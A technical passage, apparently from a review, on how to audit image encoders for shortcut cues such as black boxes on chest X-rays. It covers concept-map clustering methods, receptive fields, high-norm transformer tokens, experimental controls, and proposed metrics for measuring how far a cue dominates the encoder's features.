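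Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activations and uses the leading principal components as concepts. The amounts in *U* can be negative. Researchers often visualise a vision transformer by showing its first three components as red, green and blue. Boubekki and colleagues compared this with k-means on a transformer trained with DINOv2, and the two looked quite similar with three components or clusters. The k-means maps kept gaining detail with more clusters, while the PCA maps hardly changed beyond six components.

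This comparison depends on how they turned PCA into regions. They assigned each position to the component on which it had the largest absolute value, so two positions with values of +5 and −5 on the first component get the same colour despite lying at opposite ends of it. Later components have less variance and rarely have the largest value, so adding more of them can't change the map much. The result is a good reason not to draw regions this way, but it does not show that PCA loses the information.

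CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. *U* and *W* have no negative entries, so concepts can only add to each other. This suits a ResNet, whose blocks set negative activations to zero before passing them on. A position near a black box could then count as mostly lung and partly box, whereas k-means would assign it to only one of the two.

This difference matters for shortcut saturation. Suppose the box's influence fades over six neighbouring positions (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0), and two of the k-means centres lie at 1 and 0. The first three positions join the box's cluster and get the same colour, while the other three show no trace of the box. A map of amounts would show the gradual decline. k-means gives a clear area to measure, but its border marks only where one centre becomes nearer than another.

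A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set of concepts and describes each position with only a few of them, so it is better for searching for unknown cues than for drawing a simple map. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou et al. (2026) learn concept directions by different criteria and report better results than with PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation.

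All these methods assume something about what a concept looks like. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming that concepts belong to one class, cover a small area or match human expectations. Assuming a small area would be especially unhelpful here, since the concern is that a small cue produces a large concept. NAVE doesn't limit the size of a cluster, but it forces each position into a single cluster.

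### Tests on photographs

Boubekki and colleagues tested whether the clusters retain enough information to classify images. They reduced each image to the share of its area in each cluster and trained a random forest on these shares. A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees. On CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the forest classified 66.0% of the images correctly, compared with 56.8% for the ResNet50 that had supplied the activations.

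The clusters in this test were much finer than those in a typical map. The researchers formed 20 clusters for each class, which required the class labels, and then merged the sets, giving 4,000 clusters for CUB200. The result shows that detailed cluster proportions carry a lot of information about the species, but not that a map with five or ten colours does. Proportions also ignore where the clusters are, so a badly placed region does not lower the score. CRAFT's concepts likewise did about as well as the original network or better, even though its maps did poorly in the next test.

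That test was object localisation. The researchers drew a box around each region of a map and compared it with the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in the photograph. A region counted as a match if the two boxes overlapped by more than half of their combined area. The score was the percentage of images with at least one match. On VOC07, a set of everyday photographs, NAVE scored 63.5 using the last two blocks of a ResNet50 trained with DINO. CRAFT scored 30.5, and CONE-SHAP, which clusters the encoder's outputs for separate image patches, scored 47.3.

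These scores overestimate how well NAVE finds objects, because Boubekki and colleagues used the correct box to select the best region. Suppose a map has five regions and each has a 20% chance of matching the box, independently of the others. Choosing one at random succeeds 20% of the time, but at least one of the five matches 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The researchers acknowledge this bias and partly offset it by using a smaller inner box for each region. They also applied the rule to SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels by colour without any neural network. SLIC scored 43.1, so a method that doesn't use the encoder can reach about two thirds of NAVE's score.

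Another weakness of the comparison with CRAFT and CONE-SHAP is that NAVE used five clusters while they used ten. The next table gives NAVE's localisation scores for different numbers of clusters. "ViT-S" is a small vision transformer, and the trained encoders learned from labelled ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | VOC07, *K* = 3 | VOC07, *K* = 5 | VOC07, *K* = 7 | COCO20k, *K* = 3 | COCO20k, *K* = 5 | COCO20k, *K* = 7 |
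|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, untrained | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| ViT-S, trained | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| ResNet50, trained | 53.2 | 61.2 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 57.3 | 60.0 |

When *K* rises from 5 to 7, the ResNet50's score falls 17 points on VOC07 but rises almost 3 on COCO20k, another collection of photographs. This encoder was trained differently from the one in the comparison, so the figures don't apply directly to that one. But two extra clusters can lower a score that much, so some of NAVE's lead could come from the choice of *K*.

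The table also contains the best evidence that the maps depend on what the encoder has learned. At *K* = 5, the trained ViT-S scored 68.7 on VOC07 and the untrained one scored 45.2. Both used the same design and selection rule, so those can't explain the gap. The gap shrinks to 9 points at *K* = 3.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a well-trained encoder can score like an untrained one. A messy map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder has learned little. A larger transformer, ViT-B, also trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, scored only 44.1 on VOC07, slightly below the untrained ViT-S. The researchers suggest that it has too many parameters and divides objects into pieces that NAVE can't extract well. But a ViT-B trained with DINOv2 scored 63.8, so size alone doesn't explain the low score.

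The scores also conflict with earlier work on which encoders separate objects best. Caron et al. (2021), who introduced DINO, found that transformers trained without labels contain clearer information about object outlines than convolutional networks or transformers trained with labels. In the NAVE tests on VOC07, however, the ViT-S trained with labels scored 68.7 and the one trained with DINO scored 63.1. The two studies measured different things, and the selection rule may favour encoders that split an image into a few large regions.

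A segmentation test on COCO20k has the same bias in a stronger form. Boubekki and colleagues gave each region the ground-truth label that fitted it best. NAVE then labelled 93.5% of pixels correctly with three blocks and 76.3% with only the last block. Smaller regions tend to score higher under this rule, and a map in which every pixel was its own region would score 100%. The researchers attribute much of the higher score to smaller regions.

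### What the normalisation and scaling contribute

The classification and localisation tests also allow a check on steps 3 and 4. Boubekki and colleagues repeated them with each step switched on or off, using the last three blocks or the last two:

| Test | Both steps | Normalisation only | Scaling only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 classification, three blocks | 86.2 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.2 |
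| STL-10 classification, two blocks | 89.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| VOC07 localisation, three blocks | 60.5 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| VOC07 localisation, two blocks | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.5 |

Normalisation without scaling gave the best classification with either set of blocks. With three blocks, adding scaling lowered classification by 4 points, plausibly because it shifts about three quarters of the weight to the shallowest block. Scaling improved localisation by about 1 point with three blocks and made no real difference with two. The evidence for step 4 is therefore weak, at least in a ResNet50. In the earlier superpixel work, the maps from two ResNets looked less meaningful without these steps, but that was a visual judgement.

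Boubekki and colleagues attribute the smaller effect with two blocks to the third and fourth blocks of the dilated ResNet50 having the same number of channels. But in PyTorch's standard network, these blocks have 1,024 and 2,048 channels, and dilation makes their grids the same size without changing those numbers. A modified network could have equal numbers, in which case step 4 would divide everything by the same constant and leave the clusters unchanged. The table doesn't show which network they used, because the normalised two-block scores differ by at most 0.5 points, and random starts could account for that.

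The standard network offers a simpler explanation. The scaling creates a weight ratio of about 4 to 1 with two blocks, and about 16 to 1 between the first and last with three. Anyone who repeats the method should check the channel counts, because they determine whether the last two blocks are weighted 80% and 20% or equally.

### From photographs to X-rays

None of these tests establishes that NAVE's maps of chest X-rays are accurate. The photographs show separate objects with clear outlines, while an X-ray shows overlapping tissue whose borders can be faint. The localisation tests also clustered one image at a time with *K* = 5, whereas the X-ray maps come from clustering 200 images together with *K* = 10, using an encoder trained to detect pneumonia at one hospital.

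A ViT-S encoder trained on chest X-rays scored 42.8 on VOC07, slightly less than the untrained version. This shows only that its maps of everyday photographs are poor, which is unsurprising given its training. A relevant test would compare its maps of X-rays with radiologists' outlines of the lungs and heart, using an untrained encoder and SLIC as baselines.

The classification test would be misleading on the X-rays with black boxes. If one cluster appeared only where there was a box, a random forest could identify every healthy image in the training data from that cluster's proportion alone. It would score perfectly even if the map divided the lungs at random.

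## Ruling out other causes of a spread-out cluster

If a black box covers 1% of an X-ray and the cluster that covers it ("the box's cluster") spans 15%, the encoder may have learned to rely on the box. But the same cluster map could come from the network's architecture, the anatomy that the box hides, the encoder's exposure to boxes in training, or k-means itself. An auditor can separate these causes by mapping the same X-ray with and without the box and changing one other thing at a time.

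### Grid size and receptive fields

Some of the spread comes from rounding. In the earlier example of a 14 by 14 map, a box that covers 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, so it touches two or three of the 16-pixel squares in each direction. Colouring every square it touches fills between 2.0% and 4.6% of the map.

Each position also receives information from outside its own square. Its theoretical receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it at all. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, gives a formula for its width that works backwards through the layers from a single position:

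*r*ₗ₋₁ = *s*ₗ*r*ₗ + (*k*ₗ − *s*ₗ).

Here *r*ₗ is the width at the output of layer *l*, *k*ₗ is the width of the layer's filter and *s*ₗ is its stride, the step from one filter position to the next. A ResNet50 starts with a filter 7 pixels wide, followed by a pooling layer 3 positions wide, both with stride 2. One position in the pooling layer's output depends on 2 × 1 + (3 − 2) = 3 positions in its input, and these depend on 2 × 3 + (7 − 2) = 11 pixels.

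The theoretical receptive field doesn't show how much a distant pixel matters. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in many networks a pixel's influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian curve, so the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives that, with stride 1 and uniform filters, the effective width grows with the square root of the number of layers. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore doubles the effective width but roughly quadruples the theoretical width.

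The table applies the formula to PyTorch's ResNet50. The last column is a rough estimate of the width that contains about 95% of the influence along each axis. The estimate assumes that every filter spreads influence evenly over its inputs and that half of the signal bypasses the filters through the network's skip connections.

| Block | Theoretical width (pixels) | Estimated effective width (pixels) |
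|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 19 |
| 2 | 91 | 38 |
| 3 | 267 | 93 |
| 4, dilated or not | 427 | 145 |

By this estimate, a 22-pixel box in the middle of the image has some influence on a region in the fourth block that is 167 pixels wide and covers 56% of the image. Much of that influence will be too weak to put a position in the box's cluster. Still, a cluster of 15% is well within what the architecture allows for any conspicuous object.

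An auditor can measure an encoder's effective receptive field with the method in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). The method takes the gradient of one position's activations with respect to every input pixel, sets negative values to zero and sums the results over many images.

A more direct control is to map the same image with an encoder of the same architecture trained on images without boxes. The two encoders have identical theoretical receptive fields, so those fields can't explain a difference between the maps. Their effective receptive fields depend on the weights, so they can differ. If training with the box widened them, the widening is part of the shortcut's effect, and the auditor should not subtract it.

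### Attention in vision transformers

Distance doesn't limit the spread in a vision transformer. The network cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a vector of activations. In every block, self-attention adds a weighted sum of information from all the tokens to each token *i*:

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ).

The vector *v*ⱼ is the information from token *j*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is a learned score for its relevance to token *i*. Suppose there are 196 tokens and one of them shows the box. If all the scores are equal, the box contributes 0.5% of the sum. If its score is 4 higher than the others, it contributes 22% of the sum at every position, including the far corners, after a single block.

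Some evidence suggests that ordinary models spread information in this way. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch token most similar to the class token, which summarises the image for the classifier, and checked whether that patch lay inside the box drawn around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer and in 68.4% for a ResNet, where they used the average over all positions as the summary.

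Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those whose tokens were most similar to the summary, didn't reduce the transformer's accuracy. Shi and colleagues infer that these tokens resembled the summary because attention had carried information about the object into the background.

One test restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer. The share of images with the best match inside the object's box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The comparison isn't clean, because the restricted model was worse in general. At the least, an auditor shouldn't judge the size of a cluster in a transformer by what is normal for a ResNet.

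### Hidden anatomy and unfamiliar objects

If the box covers the edge of the diaphragm, it hides a landmark that separates lung from abdomen, so the map could change over a large area even without a shortcut. The box may also disturb the features around it, because its edges are sharp and no training image contained one.

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) found in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering* that adding a box changed the map of one of two X-rays, even in encoders trained without boxes. They suspect that the effect depends on the box's position.

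One control is to replace the black box with a patch of the same size in the same place, filled with the average grey of the surrounding tissue. Both hide the same anatomy, so if only the black box produces a large cluster, the hidden anatomy can't be the reason. If both do, the result is ambiguous, because the encoder may have learned a shortcut that responds to any patch with sharp edges. A blurred copy of the tissue that fades into its surroundings would help separate the two explanations, since it hides detail without adding edges.

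The other control is to move the box. A box in the dark margin outside the body hides no anatomy, so hidden anatomy can't explain a large cluster when the box is there. However, a box in a corner has less of the image around it, and by the estimate above it can influence about 18% of the image, compared with 56% from the middle. The auditor should therefore compare encoders with the box in the same position, and repeat the comparison for several positions.

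### Familiarity with the cue

An encoder trained without boxes could not learn to represent them from its training data or link them to a label. The suspect encoder could do both. Frequent exposure to boxes alone might lead an encoder to form a large cluster for them, even if it had not linked them to a label.

To separate the two, the auditor can train a second comparison encoder with the same number of boxes, placed regardless of label. Suppose the suspect encoder was trained on 1,000 images, with boxes on all 400 healthy ones and none of the 600 with pneumonia. The new encoder's training images would have boxes on 40% of each class, which is 160 healthy images and 240 with pneumonia. Boxes would then be equally familiar to both encoders, but the new one couldn't use them to predict the label.

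The table shows how to interpret some invented results. Each percentage is the share of the map in the box's cluster.

| Trained without boxes | Boxes unrelated to label | Boxes only on healthy images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 15% | Learned shortcut |
| 4% | 14% | 15% | Familiarity with boxes |
| 14% | 14% | 15% | Architecture, hidden anatomy or clustering |
| 14% | 4% | 15% | Unclear |

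The last row is possible because random boxes, as a kind of data augmentation, can teach an encoder to suppress boxes, which makes the suspect encoder look worse by comparison. An auditor who saw only the second and third columns would mistake this for a clear case of a learned shortcut.

Training is partly random, so one encoder per condition isn't enough. With three per condition, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all the suspect encoders have larger clusters than all the comparison encoders by luck. With four per condition, the chance is 1 in 70.

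An auditor who has the finished model but not its training data can't run this control. They can still use neutral patches and move the box, but these tests can't distinguish a shortcut from familiarity.

### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Large vision transformers can produce background clusters unrelated to a cue. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have a norm (vector length) roughly ten times the usual value. Most of these tokens are in uniform background areas, often near the border of the image. In an X-ray, they would likely appear in the dark margin.

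Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to test what they contain. Given one high-norm token, a classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. But classifiers predicted a high-norm token's position with only 22.8% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A token in a far corner could therefore contain information about a box elsewhere.

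They fix this by adding *registers*, which are extra tokens that the network can use for storage and then discards at the end. Their models trained with registers had no high-norm patch tokens.

NAVE divides every vector by its length, but this alone shouldn't break up a cluster of high-norm tokens, because they also point in nearly the same direction. In the largest DINOv2 model, *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) measured an average angle of 3.1 degrees between the high-norm tokens of an image, compared with 72.8 degrees between all its tokens. After normalisation, these angles correspond to squared distances of about 0.003 and 1.4. The average high-norm tokens of different images are only 5.5 degrees apart, so high-norm tokens from all the images could join one cluster.

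Wang and colleagues take the small angles to mean that these tokens contain hardly any information about the image, which seems to contradict Darcet and colleagues. They may both be right, because high-norm tokens are so long. Their average length is 434, so an angle of 5.5 degrees is a difference of about 42 units, while a normal token is only about 58 units long. The differences between images are therefore large enough for a classifier trained on the raw activations to find, but normalisation shrinks them to about 0.1.

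Boubekki and colleagues tested NAVE on DINOv2 models with and without registers. With five clusters, registers raised the localisation score on VOC07 from 66.0 to 66.5 for the small model and from 63.8 to 65.7 for the base model. For the four photographs they show, registers made some maps clearer, but others still had problems, especially with the base model.

This test provides little evidence about high-norm tokens, because these two models probably don't have any. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest DINOv2 sizes, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the small and base models lack them. Testing NAVE on the largest model would be more informative.

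Small models from other families can also have high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in the base version of OpenCLIP and the small version of DeiT3, so an auditor should plot the norms before NAVE normalises them. An attention map can't replace this plot, because they also found patches in DINOv2-L that received very high attention without having a high norm.

A norm plot can also miss artefacts. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that some artefact tokens have low norms. Wang and colleagues instead use the network's weights to calculate the direction in which high-norm tokens should point, and flag any token whose alignment with that direction is more than four standard deviations from the mean.

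A simpler check is to map images that lack the cue. If the same cluster appears in the same kind of background, the cue didn't create it. For models released without registers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove high-norm tokens without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that produce them. The auditor can then check whether the suspicious cluster disappears.

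Registers don't stop attention from spreading information, though. In the test by Shi and colleagues, adding registers changed the transformer's score from 42.7% to 41.5%, so a model with registers still needs a comparison encoder. They found no high-norm tokens in ResNets, so such tokens are an unlikely explanation for the ResNet50 maps of the X-rays.

### Random starts, *K* and the fitting images

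k-means can change the size of the box's cluster even when the activations stay the same. Suppose the activations lie on a line, with 100 lung positions at 0, 20 positions near the box at 4, and 10 positions on the box at 10. With *K* = 2, k-means can settle on either of two answers:

- The box's cluster contains only its own 10 positions. The total squared distance is 267.
- The box's cluster also contains the 20 nearby positions. The total is 240.

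Both answers are stable, so the random start decides whether the cluster has 10 positions or 30. Running k-means many times and keeping the lowest total gives the second answer. But if the nearby positions lie at 3.5 instead of 4, the totals become 204 and 282, and the first answer has the lower total. A small difference between two encoders can therefore look like a threefold difference in their maps. The auditor should report the range of cluster sizes over many random starts, as well as the best run.

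Cluster size also depends on *K*. The average cluster covers 20% of the map when *K* is 5 and 10% when *K* is 10, so a cluster covering 15% is smaller than average when *K* is 5 but larger than average when *K* is 10. Raising *K* may also split the box's cluster into a core and a surrounding ring. The auditor should count both if the ring appears only when the box is present.

The clusters also depend on which images k-means uses to place its centres. If none of those images has a box, k-means may assign a box in another image to the cluster for the dark margin, which is large even without boxes. Boubekki and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 images used for their X-ray maps had a box.

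To compare encoders fairly, the auditor should fit the centres on the same images for every encoder, for example 100 X-rays, each with and without a box. Each encoder needs its own centres because activations from different encoders aren't comparable. But the auditor should keep those centres fixed when comparing the two versions of an X-ray, since refitting could move borders throughout the map.

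### Shortcuts that the map can miss

Some cues have no location. Boubekki and colleagues mention a dataset of COVID X-rays on which a model relied on brightness and sharpness, among other things. A patient's sex or the type of scanner can also affect the whole image. Suppose the scanner adds the same vector to the activations at every position. When k-means clusters that image alone, all the centres move by the same vector and every position keeps its cluster. The map is then exactly the same as before. (With NAVE this is only approximately true, because it normalises the activations first.)

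Clustering images from several scanners together may reveal such a cue, because some clusters may be much more common in images from one scanner. A probe is more sensitive because it can detect a shift too small to move any position into another cluster.

A cue can also share a cluster with a core feature. NAVE, for example, grouped a watermark with the heads and tails of birds. Training may encourage this. If a black box and clear lungs both raise the score for "healthy", the encoder can represent them with similar activations, and the map may show a plausible lung cluster that also includes the box. Raising *K* or reclustering the positions in that cluster may separate the cue from the core feature.

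Finally, a shortcut can exist in the classifier head alone. Suppose a hospital freezes a general-purpose encoder and trains a new head on X-rays with boxes. The head can give a large weight to whatever features already respond to boxes. Since the encoder stays the same, none of the controls above can detect this shortcut, and the model's predictions must be tested instead.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
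|---|---|---|
| The cluster is larger than the box in every encoder | Grid size, receptive field or attention | Map the same image with an encoder trained without boxes |
| A neutral patch produces the same cluster | Hidden anatomy, or a response to sharp edges | Use a patch with soft edges and move the box into the margin |
| The cluster is large whenever training included boxes | Familiarity | Train with boxes unrelated to the label |
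| The cluster lies in uniform background, even without the cue | High-norm tokens | Plot norms and directions, or remove the tokens |
| The cluster's size changes between runs | Random starts | Report the range over many runs and several values of *K* |
| The box shares a cluster with the dark margin | Too few boxes in the fitting images | Refit with more images that contain the box |
| No region stands out, but groups of images have different cluster shares | A cue without a location | Train a probe for the suspected cue |
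| The cue shares a cluster with a core feature | Similar activations, or *K* too small | Raise *K* or cluster those positions again |
| The maps look normal, but the cue changes the prediction | A shortcut in the head, or a cue the map misses | Probe for the cue, then retrain the head on balanced data |

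## Measuring how far a shortcut dominates

Boubekki and colleagues judged saturation by eye from the concept maps of two X-rays. To quantify it, an auditor can measure the map, compare how close together the encoder places different images, or calculate how much of the variation in the features is associated with the cue. These approaches measure different things, so their results can disagree.

### Measuring the concept map

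According to Boubekki and colleagues, the black box's cluster spreads far beyond the box while the rest of the map stays largely intact. An auditor can separately measure how far the cluster spreads and how much of the remaining map stays intact. The two measures below are proposals rather than established standards, and neither has a tested threshold for saturation.

The spread ratio compares the growth of the box's cluster with the size of the box:

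(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / *B*.

*B* is the number of grid positions that the box touches. *A*₁ is the number of positions in the box's cluster, and *A*₀ is the size of the same cluster in the same X-ray without the box. The formula subtracts *A*₀ because a black box can join the cluster for the dark margin. If the margin covers 40 positions and the box adds 4, dividing 44 by 4 gives 11, which looks like severe saturation. Subtracting first gives (44 − 40) / 4 = 1, because the cluster grew only by the area of the box.

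For the rest of the map, the auditor can use the adjusted Rand index, a common measure of how well two clusterings agree. It looks at pairs of positions and ignores the colours of the clusters, so it still works if k-means has numbered them differently. The formula is

(*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*).

*S* is the number of pairs that share a cluster both with and without the box. *P*₀ is the number that share a cluster without the box, *P*₁ is the number that share one with it, and *M* is the average of the two. *E* is the overlap expected by chance, which is *P*₀*P*₁ divided by the total number of pairs. The index is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. The auditor leaves out every position in the box's cluster.

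In an invented example, two encoders divide a 14 by 14 grid over an X-ray into the same clusters: 76 positions of lung, 80 of other tissue and 40 of dark margin. The auditor inserts a box that touches 4 lung positions. In the shortcut-trained encoder, the box's cluster takes over 16 lung positions and 14 of other tissue. In the comparison encoder, it takes over 8 lung positions. In both, another 6 lung positions switch to the tissue cluster.

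| | Shortcut-trained encoder | Comparison encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Positions the box touches | 4 | 4 |
| Positions in the box's cluster | 30 | 8 |
| Spread ratio | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Remaining positions | 166 | 188 |
| Remaining positions that switch cluster | 6 | 6 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.88 | 0.89 |

For the shortcut-trained encoder, the 166 remaining positions form 13,695 pairs. Of these, 4,695 share a cluster without the box, 4,767 share one with it, and 4,371 share one in both cases. *E* is therefore 1,634 and *M* is 4,731, which gives an index of 0.88.

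The box's cluster is almost four times as large in the shortcut-trained encoder, but the rest of the map is about equally stable in both encoders. This is the local dominance that Boubekki and colleagues describe. If the auditor left out only the 4 positions under the box, the indices would be 0.68 and 0.87. The lower value could then result from a spreading cluster or from a general reorganisation of the map.

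The largest possible spread ratio is 49 for a box that touches 4 positions but about 22 for one that touches 9, so the auditor should compare boxes of the same size. The index means little if few positions remain, so the auditor should also report how many there are. Both measures need more than one image, and the controls for spread from the previous section still apply.

The spread ratio also depends on where the k-means cluster boundaries fall. One way to check this effect is to skip the clustering and calculate the cosine similarity between the activations with and without the box at each position. If these similarities fall off with distance in the same way in both encoders, a large difference in their spread ratios probably comes from the clustering.

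### Whether images lie closer by cue or by content

A cue can also dominate how an encoder arranges a whole collection of images, so that two images with the same cue lie closer together than two images of the same class. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) tested this in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* with dSprites, a dataset of small images, each showing a white square, oval or heart on a black background. They trained a convolutional network to name the shape and used the shape's horizontal position as the cue.

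At a bias of 0, position was unrelated to shape. At a bias of 0.4, they placed squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right in 40% of the training images. A third of the other images followed this pattern by chance, so the shortcut worked for about 60% of the training images. They then took 1,000 test images, calculated the cosine similarity between the network's features for every pair, and sorted the results by shape and by position.

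| Training bias | Similarity by shape | Similarity by position | Accuracy when position is unrelated to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | No pattern | Good |
| 0.4 | Clear for squares and ovals, weaker for hearts | Faint bands | Better than without bias |
| 0.7 | Less clear | More structure | Worse |
| 0.9 | No clear pattern | Clear | Close to guessing |

As the bias increases, the network gradually encodes position more and shape less. At a bias of 0.4, the network already encoded position to some extent, yet it did better on the unbiased test than a network trained without bias. O'Mahony and colleagues suspect that a weak cue helps training find a good solution. A representation that is weakly organized by the cue is therefore not a sign of harm.

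Instead of judging a similarity matrix by eye, an auditor can compute a simple score. The score is the average similarity of image pairs with the same cue but different classes, minus the average for pairs with the same class but different cues. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is +0.2, and the encoder groups images more by cue than by class. The auditor should subtract the average feature vector from each image's features before computing similarities, because features that are never negative make all images look similar.

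Two encoders can also favour the same cue in different ways. In the t-SNE maps of Le and colleagues, the vision transformer mixed benign and malignant skin lesions that had no colour patch. The ResNet18 kept the two classes apart but grouped the images by cue within each class. The simple difference above may not show this distinction, so an auditor should also look at the class and cue groups separately.

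### Measuring distance to the centre of each group

Another approach compares the features of an image with a misleading cue to the average features of the training groups. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) developed this measure in *When Listening Becomes Easier* for vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained models on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. A model that uses the shortcut does the task that matches the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction.

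Their action margin is

*m* = (*d*(*h*, *c*ₜ) − *d*(*h*, *c*ᵥ)) / *d*(*c*ₜ, *c*ᵥ),

where *d* is the distance between two vectors and *h* is the model's internal state for a swapped example. The centre *c*ₜ is the average state for the training pair with the same task, and *c*ᵥ is the average for the pair with the same viewpoint. If *h* is 9 units from *c*ₜ and 3 from *c*ᵥ, and the centres are 10 apart, the margin is +0.6. Positive values mean that the state is closer to the viewpoint's group.

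The researchers calculated the margin from the first camera image of each run, before the robot moved. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin correlated strongly with how often the robot followed the viewpoint, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83. Ignoring ties, in about nine in ten pairs of combinations, the robot followed the viewpoint more often in the one with the higher margin. The 21 combinations are not independent because they came from only seven models.

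However, *h* comes from last-layer action tokens, which the model uses to choose the robot's movement. The correlation was therefore measured close to the output and may not hold for an image encoder.

The same formula works with an encoder's features. In the X-ray example, the auditor inserts a box into pneumonia images and measures their distance to two centres, one for pneumonia images without a box and one for healthy images with a box. Suppose the box adds the same vector *v* to the features of every image, and the average features without a box are *P* for pneumonia images and *H* for healthy ones. The two centres are then *P* and *H* + *v*, and an average pneumonia image with a box lies at *P* + *v*. Its distance to the pneumonia centre is the length of *v*, and its distance to the healthy centre is the length of *P* − *H*.

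The margin is therefore positive whenever the box moves the features further than the disease does. If *v* has length 3, *P* − *H* has length 1 and they are at right angles, the margin is 2/√10, or about 0.63. The margin measures dominance directly, but the classifier head could still give no weight to the direction of *v*.

### False positives from probes and concept activation vectors

Linear probes and concept activation vectors (CAVs) are the most common tools for this kind of audit. However, a cue can be easy to decode without having much influence. For example, Gerigk and colleagues added a training objective that makes the visual signal for the task less stable. The shortcut rate of one model, π₀, fell from 99% to 0%, but across their models, linear probes could still decode the task from the image features after training.

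A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the features that separates images with a concept from images without it. Auditors usually find it by training a probe, then move the activations along this direction and measure how the model's output changes. This is meant to distinguish concepts the model uses from those it only encodes.

Both methods examine one concept at a time, so they can confuse correlated concepts. Suppose that in the audit set, 90% of melanoma images show the edge of a microscope lens and no other images do. Even if an encoder represented melanoma perfectly and ignored the lens, a lens probe could predict "lens" for every melanoma image and be correct on 90% of those images and on all the others.

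CAVs have the same problem because the directions for correlated concepts can almost coincide. In CelebA, beards and neckties appear together almost exclusively in photographs of men. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the CAVs for these two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, so pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

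### How ICON divides up the variance

Rane and colleagues propose a method called ICON, which analyses all the concepts together and estimates what share of a layer's variance belongs to each. It needs an audit set with labels for every concept, and it works in five steps:

1. Put the layer's features into one matrix, with a row per image, and the concepts and the true class into another. Rescale every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
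2. Use partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the features and a weighted sum of the concepts with the largest possible covariance. This pair of sums is the first component.
3. Subtract what the component accounts for and repeat. Stop when a new component explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two matrices.
4. Calculate how much of the layer's variance each component carries, and how much of that the concepts explain.
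5. Divide the explained part among the concepts. Take the concept with the largest weight in the component first, and give each later concept only the variance that it adds.

Each concept's total is the sum of its shares across all components. These totals and the unexplained share, which is what the concepts can't explain, sum to 1.

Step 5 suppresses false positives. Suppose melanoma and the lens have a correlation of 0.6 in the audit set, and a component of the features responds only to melanoma. If the component's correlation with melanoma is 0.8, its correlation with the lens is 0.48. On its own, the lens seems to explain 0.48², or 23%, of the component's variance. ICON first attributes 64% of the variance to melanoma, and the lens then explains no additional variance.

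The same rule can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the component's correlations are 0.75 with melanoma and 0.70 with the lens. Together they explain 66% of its variance, of which ICON assigns 56% to melanoma and only 10% to the lens. If the correlations were swapped, the lens would get 56%. A difference of 0.05 between the correlations could easily come from the choice of images.

An audit set in which the cue is unrelated to the label avoids this problem, because there is no shared variance to assign. If every healthy X-ray in the audit set has a box and no other X-ray does, the box and the label are the same variable, so no statistical method can separate them.

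### Testing ICON on skin images

Rane and colleagues trained ten VGG-16 networks on skin images from ISIC 2019. For each network, they inserted a microscope lens into a different percentage of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 points. They audited all ten on the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the lens. The lens's share at the logits (the raw class scores) rose from about 0% to 43% as the percentage of training melanomas with the lens increased.

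The 43% is a share of only the variance that the nine artefacts and nine classes explain. For the network trained with 40% of melanomas marked, about 42% of the variance at the logits was unexplained. If the same holds for the 90% network, the lens accounts for about 25% of the total variance. In the hidden layers, the unexplained share was about 80% or more.

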